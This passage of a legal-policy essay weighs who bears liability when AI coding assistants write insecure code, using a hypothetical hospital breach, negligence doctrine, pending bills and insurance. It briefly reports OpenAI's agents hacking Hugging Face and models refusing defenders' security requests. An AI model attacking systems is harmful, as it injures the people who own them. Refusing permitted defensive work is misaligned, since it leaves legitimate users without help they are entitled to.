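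Alder has another difficulty, because it never used the assistant and the program that failed was Norfield's. American courts usually hold a component's maker liable only if the component was itself defective, or if its maker took a substantial part in designing the finished product. The assistant's maker would compare itself to a company that sells drills to a furniture factory. That comparison was fairly good for the Copilot of 2021, which finished a programmer's lines, but it is less convincing for an agent that designs, writes and tests the whole upload page.

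Even if the court accepted all this, Alder would generally have to show that a safer design was reasonable. Such evidence could look like the results of a task set by Wu and colleagues, in which agents had to write code that imports settings from an uploaded file. Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used a default method that acts on instructions hidden in the file. It wrote 33 checks of its own, and its code passed every hidden test of whether it worked but failed every hidden security test. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version of the same method.

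A claimant could argue that a safer design was available because a rival tool got the same task right. The toolmaker would answer that every agent does badly on some tasks. On 62 of the 450 tasks, only one of the six agents succeeded, so a claimant can always pick an example after the event. The one-sentence reminder is stronger evidence of a safer design. A toolmaker could easily add it to the tool's standard instructions, and for three of the four agents it greatly increased the share of secure code without much loss of function. But the similar instruction to Claude Code made working code less common and barely improved the combined result, so a court couldn't assume that the reminder helps every tool.

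Product status would not remove the economic loss rule either, so an injured patient would still have a better chance than Alder.

No American suit directly about insecure AI-written code appears to have been filed in 2026. The closest earlier case involves Tea, a dating-advice app that suffered a breach of sensitive personal information in 2025. Users sued the company that released the app for negligence, and critics alleged that it had relied on AI-written code (Bloomberg Law's *Trouble Brews for Tea App Amid Vibe Coding Allegations* (2025)).

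In September 2026, a nonprofit law group sued OpenAI in California over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The group argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). A ruling could clarify when a developer is responsible for what its agents do. It would help Alder less, because the suit is not about code that a customer shipped. No agent attacked the hospital, and the assistant's code reached the released program through Norfield's programmer. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

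### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Congress could settle some of these questions by passing the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which would treat the assistant as a product but would not cover the upload program.

Under the bill, a claimant can win against an AI system's developer by proving that the developer designed the system carelessly, failed to give adequate warnings, or broke an express promise about it. The developer is also liable, even if it took all possible care, if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous. To prove careless design, the claimant must normally show that a reasonable alternative existed. A notice telling programmers to review a coding assistant's code would help the developer against a claim about warnings, but not necessarily against one about design.

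Two of the bill's provisions would matter a great deal for software flaws. One counts financial injury as harm, so a claimant would not need to show a bodily injury or a ruined server. The other makes contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which could invalidate a clause that caps liability at one year's fees.

The bill lets individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue, but it doesn't list companies. Alder apparently could not claim for its $15 million loss, the largest of any party, even though its patients could claim for their stolen records. This may be a drafting mistake, because the bill's headings refer to "harm to business or consumer" and it defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation. If the sponsors want to protect hospitals and small businesses, they need to add them to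 the list of those who can sue.

Under the bill, Norfield would be a "deployer", meaning somebody who uses the AI system. A deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, and accepting the assistant's suggestion counts as neither. If the toolmaker is in court and can pay, the judge must normally dismiss the deployer from the case. Patients could still sue Norfield under state law over its own program, but the federal claim would mainly target the toolmaker.

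This arrangement suits a chatbot that harms its user better than it suits a coding assistant, whose deployer is a professional company that can inspect the output before anyone else depends on it. Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) also objected that the bill's findings seemed to refer to chatbot litigation in which no court had yet decided liability. The bill would apply to harm that occurred before it became law, so toolmakers could face claims over code their tools wrote years earlier.

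Other proposals divide responsibility differently. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written a template for a state bill that would treat the most capable AI models as products. The bill would void contracts that push a developer's liability onto other businesses, and it would not target ordinary software developers (Future of Life Institute, 2026). It would also allow joint and several liability along the chain of companies behind a harmful model, so a victim could collect the full amount from any liable company. An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), has rules for developers and deployers much like those in the AI LEAD Act. A more recent Senate bill has similar rules and adds a duty of care for chatbots (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to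 AI Liability*).

Under certain conditions, the RISE Act would protect AI developers from claims over errors that arise when a "learned professional" uses AI to provide professional services, according to the text on congress.wiki. Doctors and lawyers fit that description, but programmers may not, since nobody needs a licence to write software. The reasoning behind the bill still resembles the case for holding Norfield responsible, which is that an expert who uses a tool should check its work.

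Several proposals from autumn 2026 concern harm caused directly by AI agents. Senator Hawley wants to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's report on a hearing, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). At that hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm went further and recommended strict liability for AI developers. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents (Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Omitting one check would rarely be reckless, so a recklessness rule would probably not make Norfield's toolmaker liable. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act may be more relevant because it would make it easier for third parties, such as Alder, to sue AI developers (Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).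 But the draft is about harm caused by agents and might not cover code that a vendor reviewed and released.

None of these bills seems likely to pass before the current Congress ends. Democrats are preparing further legislation on company liability for the next Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report.

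### Should the toolmaker share the cost?

The best argument for leaving responsibility with Norfield is that it knows what the program is for. The toolmaker can't tell whether an upload page will receive holiday photographs or hospital scans, who is allowed to use it, or what else runs on the same server. The test results support this argument, because agents did worst on flaws where the defence depended on a policy that nobody had told them, and a vendor is much better placed than a toolmaker to supply that policy.

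Norfield also controls what happens to the code after it is written. It can review the page, delay the release and send out a patch. If it could pass the whole cost to the toolmaker, it would have less reason to do any of this. Holding one company responsible is also simpler for victims, who would otherwise have to work out which model wrote which line. A toolmaker that had to insure every program its customers released would probably charge far more or refuse to serve hospitals' suppliers.

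But any page that saves files under names chosen by strangers needs to check those names, whatever the files contain, so Norfield's flaw didn't depend on an unstated policy. The assistant may have left out the same check for hundreds of other vendors. If each has to discover the mistake separately, some will discover it through a break-in. The toolmaker can change the tool once, and every vendor that uses it afterwards benefits. Lovable's disabled database setting is a similar case, and many of Lovable's customers wouldn't know the setting exists.

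It also matters who can pay. A single hospital's loss could bankrupt a vendor with a few dozen employees, while a large AI developer could pay and spread the cost over millions of customers. This gives victims a reason to sue the toolmaker, but it is a weak reason to call the toolmaker responsible, because it applies equally well to Norfield's bank.

A reasonable compromise would hold the vendor responsible first. The toolmaker would share the cost if it knew or should have known that its tool kept making a particular mistake, could have corrected the mistake without knowing the customer's plans, and didn't. A toolmaker that advertised its tool's code as secure should also answer for that claim. Under this rule, Norfield's toolmaker would owe nothing for the first missing check anyone reported, but it would owe something if researchers had told it in January that the assistant left out checks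 on file names and the assistant was still doing so in March.

The rule has to include "should have known" because a toolmaker might otherwise avoid studying its own mistakes. Outside researchers now publish tests by type of flaw, and a company whose agent fails most file-handling tasks would struggle to claim it had no warning.

Proof may be the bigger obstacle. To make the toolmaker pay, someone must show that its tool wrote the flawed line, and the Georgia Tech researchers found that projects often lose the evidence. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that companies may need to document how they use AI tools to show reasonable security after a breach. The same records would let Norfield prove where the upload page came from, but Norfield may be reluctant to produce them because they would also show how little time its programmer spent reviewing the page.

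Correcting the tool doesn't fix programs that vendors have already shipped. The toolmaker may still be able to help with those if it logged which customers received the faulty code. It could tell each customer about the flaw in that customer's program without revealing anything about the others. If the toolmaker had spotted the pattern in April and written to Norfield then, Norfield would have had about two more months to patch the page before criminals reached Alder.

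## What counts as reasonable care when AI can search for flaws?

An AI model found in June that the check was missing, so Norfield might have found this in March by running a similar model before shipping the upload page. In a negligence case, Alder would argue that a reasonable vendor would have run one.

Alder would first need a judge to accept that Norfield owed it a duty of care. As Musser explains, judges usually decide whether a duty exists, and juries decide whether the defendant's conduct fell short of it. The economic loss rule and doubts about any duty to guard against crime could end the case there. If Alder gets past them, or if the injured stroke patient sues instead, the jury has to decide how much care was enough.

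### The Hand test

The best-known method for judging reasonable care comes from a shipping accident. In January 1944, a barge carrying flour broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had adjusted its mooring lines. The barge hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it, and sank. The barge's attendant could have called for help in time if he had been aboard, but he had been ashore for 21 hours.

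In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand concluded that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

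P × L is the expected loss, so a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $10,000. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the cost of a precaution should be compared with only the part of the expected loss that it prevents. L includes harm to other people, even if the vendor's licence frees it from paying for that harm.

American juries rarely do this calculation. Judges usually ask them what a reasonable person would have done, and Hand admitted in 1949 that nobody has the statistics to calculate the probability of harm. But the formula shows which facts matter and whether each makes a finding of negligence more or less likely.

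### Should Norfield have scanned its program?

All the figures in this example are invented. In March, Norfield considers paying $20,000 for an AI scan of its program. Without the scan, there is a 2 percent chance that, within a year, criminals will break into a hospital through a flaw the scan would have found. Such a break-in would cost $15 million, as the one at Alder did. The expected loss is $300,000, so skipping the scan looks careless.

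But a scan protects nobody until someone checks the results and fixes the flaws. Suppose the model reports 400 suspected flaws and Norfield spends $300 checking each one. Of these, 340 are false alarms and 60 are real. Fixing each real flaw, then testing and releasing the fix, costs $5,000. The whole job now costs $440,000, which is more than the expected loss, so the answer is reversed.

The result reverses again if Norfield does only the most urgent part of the work. Suppose strangers can reach 40 of the 400 suspected flaws over the internet, and that ten of those 40 are real and account for four fifths of the risk.

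| Precaution | Cost (B) | Expected loss prevented (P × L) | Careless to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan, ignoring the work that follows | $20,000 | $300,000 | Apparently |
| Scan, then check and fix everything | $440,000 | $300,000 | No |
| Scan, then check and fix only what strangers can reach | $82,000 | $240,000 | Yes |
| After that, check and fix the rest | $358,000 more | $60,000 more | No |

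On these figures, Norfield should scan its program, fix ten flaws and knowingly leave fifty, at least for now. Many people would find that uncomfortable, and a jury might too if criminals later used one of the fifty.

AI can change the last row in two ways. If it cut the cost of checking for and fixing the remaining flaws from $358,000 to $35,800, Norfield should do the work, because the expected loss from those flaws is $60,000. Norfield should also do it if criminals' use of AI raised the risk from those flaws from 0.4 to 2.4 percent, because the expected loss would then be $360,000, just above the current cost.

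The burden also includes the risk that a patch causes harm. Security Boulevard's *Whack-a-Mole on Steroids*, a commentary on automated repair, gives the examples of an AI-written patch that corrupts databases or disables medical devices. If Norfield's ten hurried fixes had a 1 percent chance of causing $15 million of damage, the third option would cost $232,000 and would barely be worthwhile.

The result also depends heavily on P, which nobody knows. The third option stops being worthwhile if the ten flaws carry a risk below about 0.55 percent, and each side would hire an expert to argue over the actual risk. The number of customers matters too, because a fix costs roughly the same whether four hospitals use the program or four hundred, while the possible loss grows with each added customer.

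### When a whole industry lags

Norfield might reply that hardly any vendor of its size was scanning with AI in March. Courts take common practice seriously as evidence of what is reasonable, but it isn't a complete defence.

The leading case on whether following common practice counts as reasonable care is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast met a gale off New Jersey, and two barges sank. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed the weather forecasts. Another captain who had received a forecast took shelter, and three more followed him. Most tug companies didn't supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

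This doesn't mean that a vendor must buy every new tool. By 1928 radios worked, and the captains who used them had reached safety. Norfield's lawyers would stress that it released its program in March 2026, before Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview in April. A court should judge Norfield by the tools available in March. The same argument would be much weaker for a program released in December.

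OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, a 2026 open letter with a list of supporting organisations, urges every organisation to use cheaper models for broad coverage and the most capable ones for the hardest problems, and to hold AI-generated code to a higher standard. A claimant could use the letter to show that the industry knew about the danger and the remedy. It is weaker evidence of what companies do, since people sign open letters partly because others aren't yet doing what they recommend. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in these recommendations because it sells AI models.

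Scanning carelessly could be negligent too. Security Boulevard's commentary predicts that claimants will fault companies both for not using AI and for relying on it without enough human oversight, and that "We trusted the model" won't satisfy a jury. A vendor that cancels its other tests after an AI scan returns no warnings has arguably become less careful.

Alder may not need an argument about AI scanning. Norfield's mistake is called *directory traversal*, and CISA and the FBI urged vendors to eliminate it in May 2024, when CISA's list of exploited flaws already included 55 of this kind. Ordinary checking tools and a competent reviewer often catch it. AI scanning matters more for subtle flaws that those methods would probably miss.

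### Vendors without the best models

Hand wrote about *available* devices, and the most capable models are not available to everyone. In August 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber only to vetted defenders, many of whom had complained that leading models often refused to help them. The new model refuses fewer security requests than the ordinary one, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

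It would be unfair to call a vendor careless for not using a model it couldn't get. But the vendor may still have to explain why it never applied for access or didn't use models anyone can buy. Under the Hand test, a vendor could easily be negligent for not running a publicly available model that costs a few hundred dollars to run, even if that model finds only half as many flaws as the restricted one.

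Lack of money is a weaker excuse. Negligence law generally applies the same standard to rich and poor defendants, so a ten-person vendor can't use its lack of a security budget to justify shipping a dangerous program to hospitals. The number of customers it has and the harm its program can do matter more. A small company that makes a recipe app can reasonably do much less than Norfield.

In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised AI access, training and support for defenders of essential services. For small operators such as hospitals and water utilities, OpenAI plans to rely partly on outside security companies to run the models. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* points out that this shifts some of the risk of oversight onto those companies. As access improves, the excuse that a vendor couldn't get a good model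 will lose credibility. The subsidies also bring OpenAI customers, so the company benefits if courts come to expect AI scanning.

### What a warning changes

The AI developer changed both sides of the Hand test when it wrote to Norfield on 8 June. Norfield no longer had to pay for a search, and P changed from the chance that the program contained some undiscovered flaw to the chance that criminals would find a particular flaw that someone else had already found.

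Suppose each week of delay carried a 0.5 percent chance of a $15 million break-in, an expected loss of $75,000 a week. If Norfield could have hired a contractor for $20,000 to finish the patch a week sooner, it should have done so. It should also have considered stopgaps, which OpenAI's open letter recommends where an organisation can't install a patch without disrupting essential services. Norfield could have asked hospitals to switch off the upload page and receive scans another way. That request might have shown attackers where to look, but by July one group had found the flaw without any hint.

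Now suppose the letter had listed a thousand flaws. If Norfield's engineers can fix ten a week, the last repair will come almost two years later. The Hand test implies that Norfield should start with the repairs that prevent the most expected harm for each hour of work. That usually means:

1. flaws that attackers are already using;
2. flaws that a stranger can reach without a password and use to run programs or read patient records;
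3. flaws that need a stolen login or an unusual setup;
4. flaws that can merely crash a program which restarts by itself.

A severity score is not enough for this ranking. Jay Jacobs and colleagues found in 2020 that attackers had used only about 5 percent of the flaws published over a decade, and that many high-scoring flaws had never been used. That percentage may be out of date, since writing an exploit takes much less skill with AI. Norfield could also save time by looking for common causes. If two hundred of the thousand flaws come from careless handling of file names, one safe function used throughout the program might remove them all.

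American law sets no general deadline for a vendor's patch. By convention, whoever finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, but meeting or missing that date doesn't settle whether the vendor took reasonable care. In 2021 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix newly listed flaws that attackers were using, normally within two weeks, but that order applied to agencies as users of software. A list of reasons to hurry is a better guide for vendors. Under OpenAI's five-stage response plan, according to Zorz, the people handling a flaw would revisit their timetable if attackers start using it, if details leak, if a public patch reveals it or if slow repairs raise the risk to users. Each of these events raises P, so a court could reasonably expect a vendor to respond to them.

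A vendor with a long queue also faces a danger in court, because the jury will hear about the one flaw that criminals used and may forget the other 999. If Norfield wrote down at the time why it ranked that flaw 600th, the note could be its best defence, but a bad reason could make the note Alder's best evidence.

### No duty under the Act, but perhaps a duty anyway

The 2015 Act's liability section (6 U.S.C. 1505) creates no duty to act on an indicator, but it doesn't expressly cancel a duty of care under other law. It also preserves any defences a company has under other law.

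If Norfield already owed hospitals a duty of care, the letter helps to show what it knew and how foreseeable the attack was. Norfield could object that using the letter this way in effect imposes the duty that Congress declined to create, and that companies will avoid sharing programmes if every message can become evidence against them. That is a fair policy argument, but it has little support in the text, which refers only to duties the Act itself creates. Congress also knows how to keep a document out of court, as it did for incident reports in a 2022 law.

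Whether a warning gives a vendor notice also depends on its form. A letter to Norfield describing a flaw in Norfield's own program plainly does. A feed that delivers 50,000 addresses and file fingerprints a day does so less clearly, because no reasonable company reads every entry and most have nothing to do with its products. A vendor that joins such a feed should still search it automatically for its own product names. With that search in place, Norfield's failure to read an entry about the upload page would be difficult to excuse.

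### Does liability reward not looking?

If Norfield scans its program and postpones a repair, Alder can prove its case with Norfield's own records. If Norfield never scans, Alder has to prove that a reasonable vendor would have scanned and that the scan would have found the flaw. A cynical vendor may therefore decide that it is safer not to scan.

The invented figures from March show how strong this incentive could be. Suppose that after a break-in, Alder wins 20 percent of the time if Norfield never scanned and 70 percent of the time if Norfield found the flaw and left it. Without a scan, Norfield's expected liability is 2 percent × 20 percent × $15 million, or $60,000. If it scans and fixes the ten urgent flaws, the risk falls to 0.4 percent and its expected liability is 0.4 percent × 70 percent × $15 million, or $42,000. Norfield would spend $82,000 to cut its expected liability by $18,000,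 even though the precaution prevents $240,000 of expected harm.

Courts can change that result by treating a failure to search as carelessness. If Alder also won 70 percent of cases in which Norfield hadn't scanned, Norfield's expected liability without a scan would rise to $210,000. Scanning would then save Norfield $168,000, about twice the cost of the scan. The saving would be larger if juries accepted that Norfield had good reasons for postponing the other repairs. So the worry is justified if vendors are liable only for flaws they knew about, but much less so if they are also liable for flaws they should have known about.

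Alder still has the problem of proving what a model would have found in March. It could run the old model on the old program, if the model is still available. But a model can give different answers each time it runs, and an expert who knows where the flaw is may unconsciously write a prompt that leads the model to it.

Staying ignorant of flaws is also harder than it used to be. AI developers, customers and criminals can all search Norfield's program, so the company may learn of a flaw anyway, with less time to act on it. European law further reduces the incentive not to look, because a maker who argues that a defect was undiscoverable must show that nobody could have discovered it.

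Legislators can also protect companies that search for flaws without excusing the flaws themselves. Under Utah's 2021 law on data breaches, a company can lose its legal defence if it had actual notice of a threat and didn't act within a reasonable time, but a risk assessment carried out to improve security doesn't count as notice. This exception encourages companies to look for flaws, but read literally, it might also let a company ignore an assessment that describes a serious flaw and keep its defence. A better rule would give the company a reasonable period to rank its findings and start repairs, and then treat it as having notice of them.

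A similar federal rule of evidence already applies to repairs. Claimants generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the defendant was negligent or that its product was defective. Alder therefore couldn't use the August patch to prove that Norfield was careless in July. The rule doesn't cover the scan results that Norfield had before the break-in.

### Rules, processes or products

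Juries deciding one case at a time will give vendors little guidance, and different juries may disagree, so many people have proposed writing a standard in advance. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) surveyed 123 articles on the subject and found that proposals for liability often require both that the vendor failed to follow good practice and that the insecurity showed itself in some way.

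In *Standards for Software Liability*, Jim Dempsey of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center proposes that the law set definite minimum rules for products and give a safe harbour to vendors that follow a demanding development process. Congress would pass the law and a regulator would fill in the details. *Stanford's Dempsey calls for mix of legislation and standards* (Livesay, 2024) reports that the regulator would base the minimum on common flaws that attackers routinely exploit.

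Norfield would probably fail the minimum, because directory traversal is the sort of flaw that belongs on the list. Its development process would not excuse that failure. A vendor that followed the approved process but missed a subtle flaw would not be liable, and its customers would bear the loss.

The process standard is the hard part to write. Tidelift's *Software liability changes are coming. Are you ready* quotes the Biden administration's 2023 strategy, whose safe harbour would have drawn on current best practices, including a secure development framework from NIST. But Dempsey concluded that no existing framework was definite enough, although the pieces were available. AI makes the task harder, because a regulator that required an AI scan in 2026 without specifying how good the model must be would soon be protecting vendors that used obsolete models. A list of routinely exploited flaws,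 meanwhile, always comes too late for the first victims of a new kind of flaw.

Another proposal in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, would give vendors full immunity if they met requirements that include defined steps for developing and maintaining code. It compares this to American copyright law, which protects online services that remove infringing material after receiving notice. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because removing a film ends the harm from that copy, while a vendor can complete every required step and still ship a program that lets intruders into a hospital's computer systems. If vendors only had to act after receiving notice of a flaw, as with copyright, they would again have a reason not to look for flaws.

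Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky reject a checklist as the basis for liability. In a 2023 article, they argued that product liability was a better basis than negligence for a federal law, according to the Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023). As Lawfare describes their test, a court would ask whether the vendor could and should have chosen a different design, given the feasible alternatives and the risks it could have known about, including those that were "unknown but reasonably discoverable".

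That phrase makes the proposal unusually well suited to AI because, as models improve, more flaws become reasonably discoverable and the standard rises without new legislation. It also leaves vendors uncertain, since they might learn only at trial that a court considers a flaw discoverable.

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that American courts already judge many product designs in a similar way, following a 1998 restatement of the law that weighs risk against usefulness. Jurors would still weigh something like B against P × L, but they would be judging the upload page instead of Norfield's efforts. That would help Alder, because the missing check was cheap to add, regardless of how Norfield's procedures looked on paper.

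For flaws like Norfield's, Dempsey's minimum seems better, because everyone knows the answer in advance and no expert has to estimate P. For subtler flaws, there is a trade-off between giving careful vendors certainty and giving victims compensation. A safe harbour that expired unless vendors kept searching with current, generally available tools would reduce that trade-off.

### What states and insurers already do

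Ohio, Utah and Connecticut have safe harbours that protect companies after data breaches, according to *Software liability* by R Street, a free-market think tank. Ohio's 2018 law gives a company a defence against certain claims if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as one from NIST. Connecticut's law protects only against punitive damages, the extra money that courts award to punish bad conduct. In 2025, Texas passed a similar limit for businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

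These laws mainly help organisations that hold personal data. Alder might use one as a defence against its patients' claims, but that wouldn't help it recover anything from Norfield, and the patients could be left with nobody to pay them. The R Street article also quotes Pugh, who helped to draft an unsuccessful New Jersey bill and thinks that laws like these could be a model for software vendors. Under the bill, a company could have asked a state department for a non-binding opinion on whether its programme qualified. Such an opinion would help a small vendor, but extending these laws to vendors makes most sense if vendors are first liable for something, because under current law many would be protected from claims that already fail.

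Insurers set standards differently, by asking about a company's security before they quote a price, and they can also write deadlines into a policy. In 2021 the insurer Chubb introduced terms that gave customers 45 days to install a patch for a flaw listed in the National Vulnerability Database. After that, the customer bore a growing share of any loss from the flaw. Terms like these give Birch a reason to patch even if nobody sues it. Insurers could similarly charge less to vendors that scan their code and repair urgent flaws quickly.

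Insurance doesn't determine who is legally responsible. After the MOVEit thefts, Progress Software planned to collect the full $15 million from its cyber insurance and had so far avoided liability for its customers' losses, according to Dark Reading's *Software Security*. If a vendor rarely has to pay its customers, its insurer has little reason to care about their losses. Alder's insurer does care, but if it paid Alder and then tried to recover the money from Norfield, it would face the same licence terms as Alder.

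Insurers also struggle when one flaw, or one faulty automated patch, harms thousands of customers at once. They may respond by setting low coverage limits or excluding widespread attacks, which would leave victims uncovered in the worst cases.

### OpenAI's blueprint

In October 2026 OpenAI published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a plan that relies more on regulation. The company urges governments to require AI developers, services that host models, organisations that offer AI products, and users to secure the systems they control. It argues that defenders have a brief advantage before strong hacking abilities become widely available. It also lists insecure software and underfunded maintenance among the problems to solve.

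Much would depend on what "control" means. Norfield controls its source code and update service, but Birch controls the server where the program runs. A duty attached to the code would make Norfield responsible for writing a patch, and a duty attached to the server would make Birch responsible for installing it quickly. Neither duty would necessarily entitle Alder to compensation.

OpenAI has taken positions on liability elsewhere that are hard to reconcile. In April 2026 it supported an Illinois bill that would limit lawsuits against AI developers over catastrophes, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer would have to show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly, and that it had published safety reports. But OpenAI's separate framework for AI governance includes liability for severe harms with no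 blanket safe harbour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI a markup* points out that this is only a single principle, and somebody still has to turn it into a workable standard. The two positions might be consistent if the Illinois protection doesn't count as a blanket one, since it has conditions. Neither addresses Alder's $15 million loss, which is far below the bill's threshold of $1 billion in property damage.

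OpenAI has experience of both defence and attack, since its models find flaws for defenders and its agents broke into Hugging Face. It is also being sued over that attack and sells the tools that a stricter standard would require. These interests don't make its advice wrong, but governments should be wary of any rule that defines reasonable care as using a particular class of model or vetted-access programme.

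### Open source and protection for sharing

The proposals also differ over volunteers and over whether a company can earn protection by sharing threat information.

| Approach | Who pays after a break-in | Who sets the standard | Open source | Does sharing earn protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempsey | Vendor below the minimum; customer if the safe harbour applies | Congress, a regulator and technical bodies | Depends on whom Congress covers | Only if the process standard includes it |
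| Sharma and Zipursky | Vendor of a defective product | Courts, case by case | Product law normally covers commercial sellers, not volunteers | Sharing doesn't make a defective design safe |
| State safe harbours | Often the people whose data was stolen | Legislatures, using existing frameworks | Little direct effect | Not by itself |
| Insurance | Insurer, up to the policy limit | Insurers, through prices and terms | Vendors may have to track free components | Perhaps a lower price, but no immunity |
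| OpenAI's blueprint | Each organisation bears the cost of securing what it controls | Governments | Depends on who controls the system | A security duty alone gives no immunity |

The simplest rule for open source is to hold the company that assembles the final product responsible. The Atlantic Council (2022) favoured this over making everyone in the chain liable. If Norfield built its upload page from a volunteer's free code, it would have to scan that code or pay somebody to maintain it. Tidelift, which quoted the Biden administration's similar position, sells services related to open-source maintenance and would benefit from that demand. The rule is still sensible, because Norfield earns money from the program and can test the finished product. It works less well when a hospital installs free software directly, because there is no commercial assembler to sue.

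If Norfield learns in July that criminals are using its flaw and warns every hospital that day, it has probably reduced the harm, and a jury should count that in its favour when judging its conduct after the discovery. But the warning can't make up for skipping the check in March. A legislature could go further and make prompt warnings a condition of any safe harbour, so that Norfield would lose the protection if it kept quiet.
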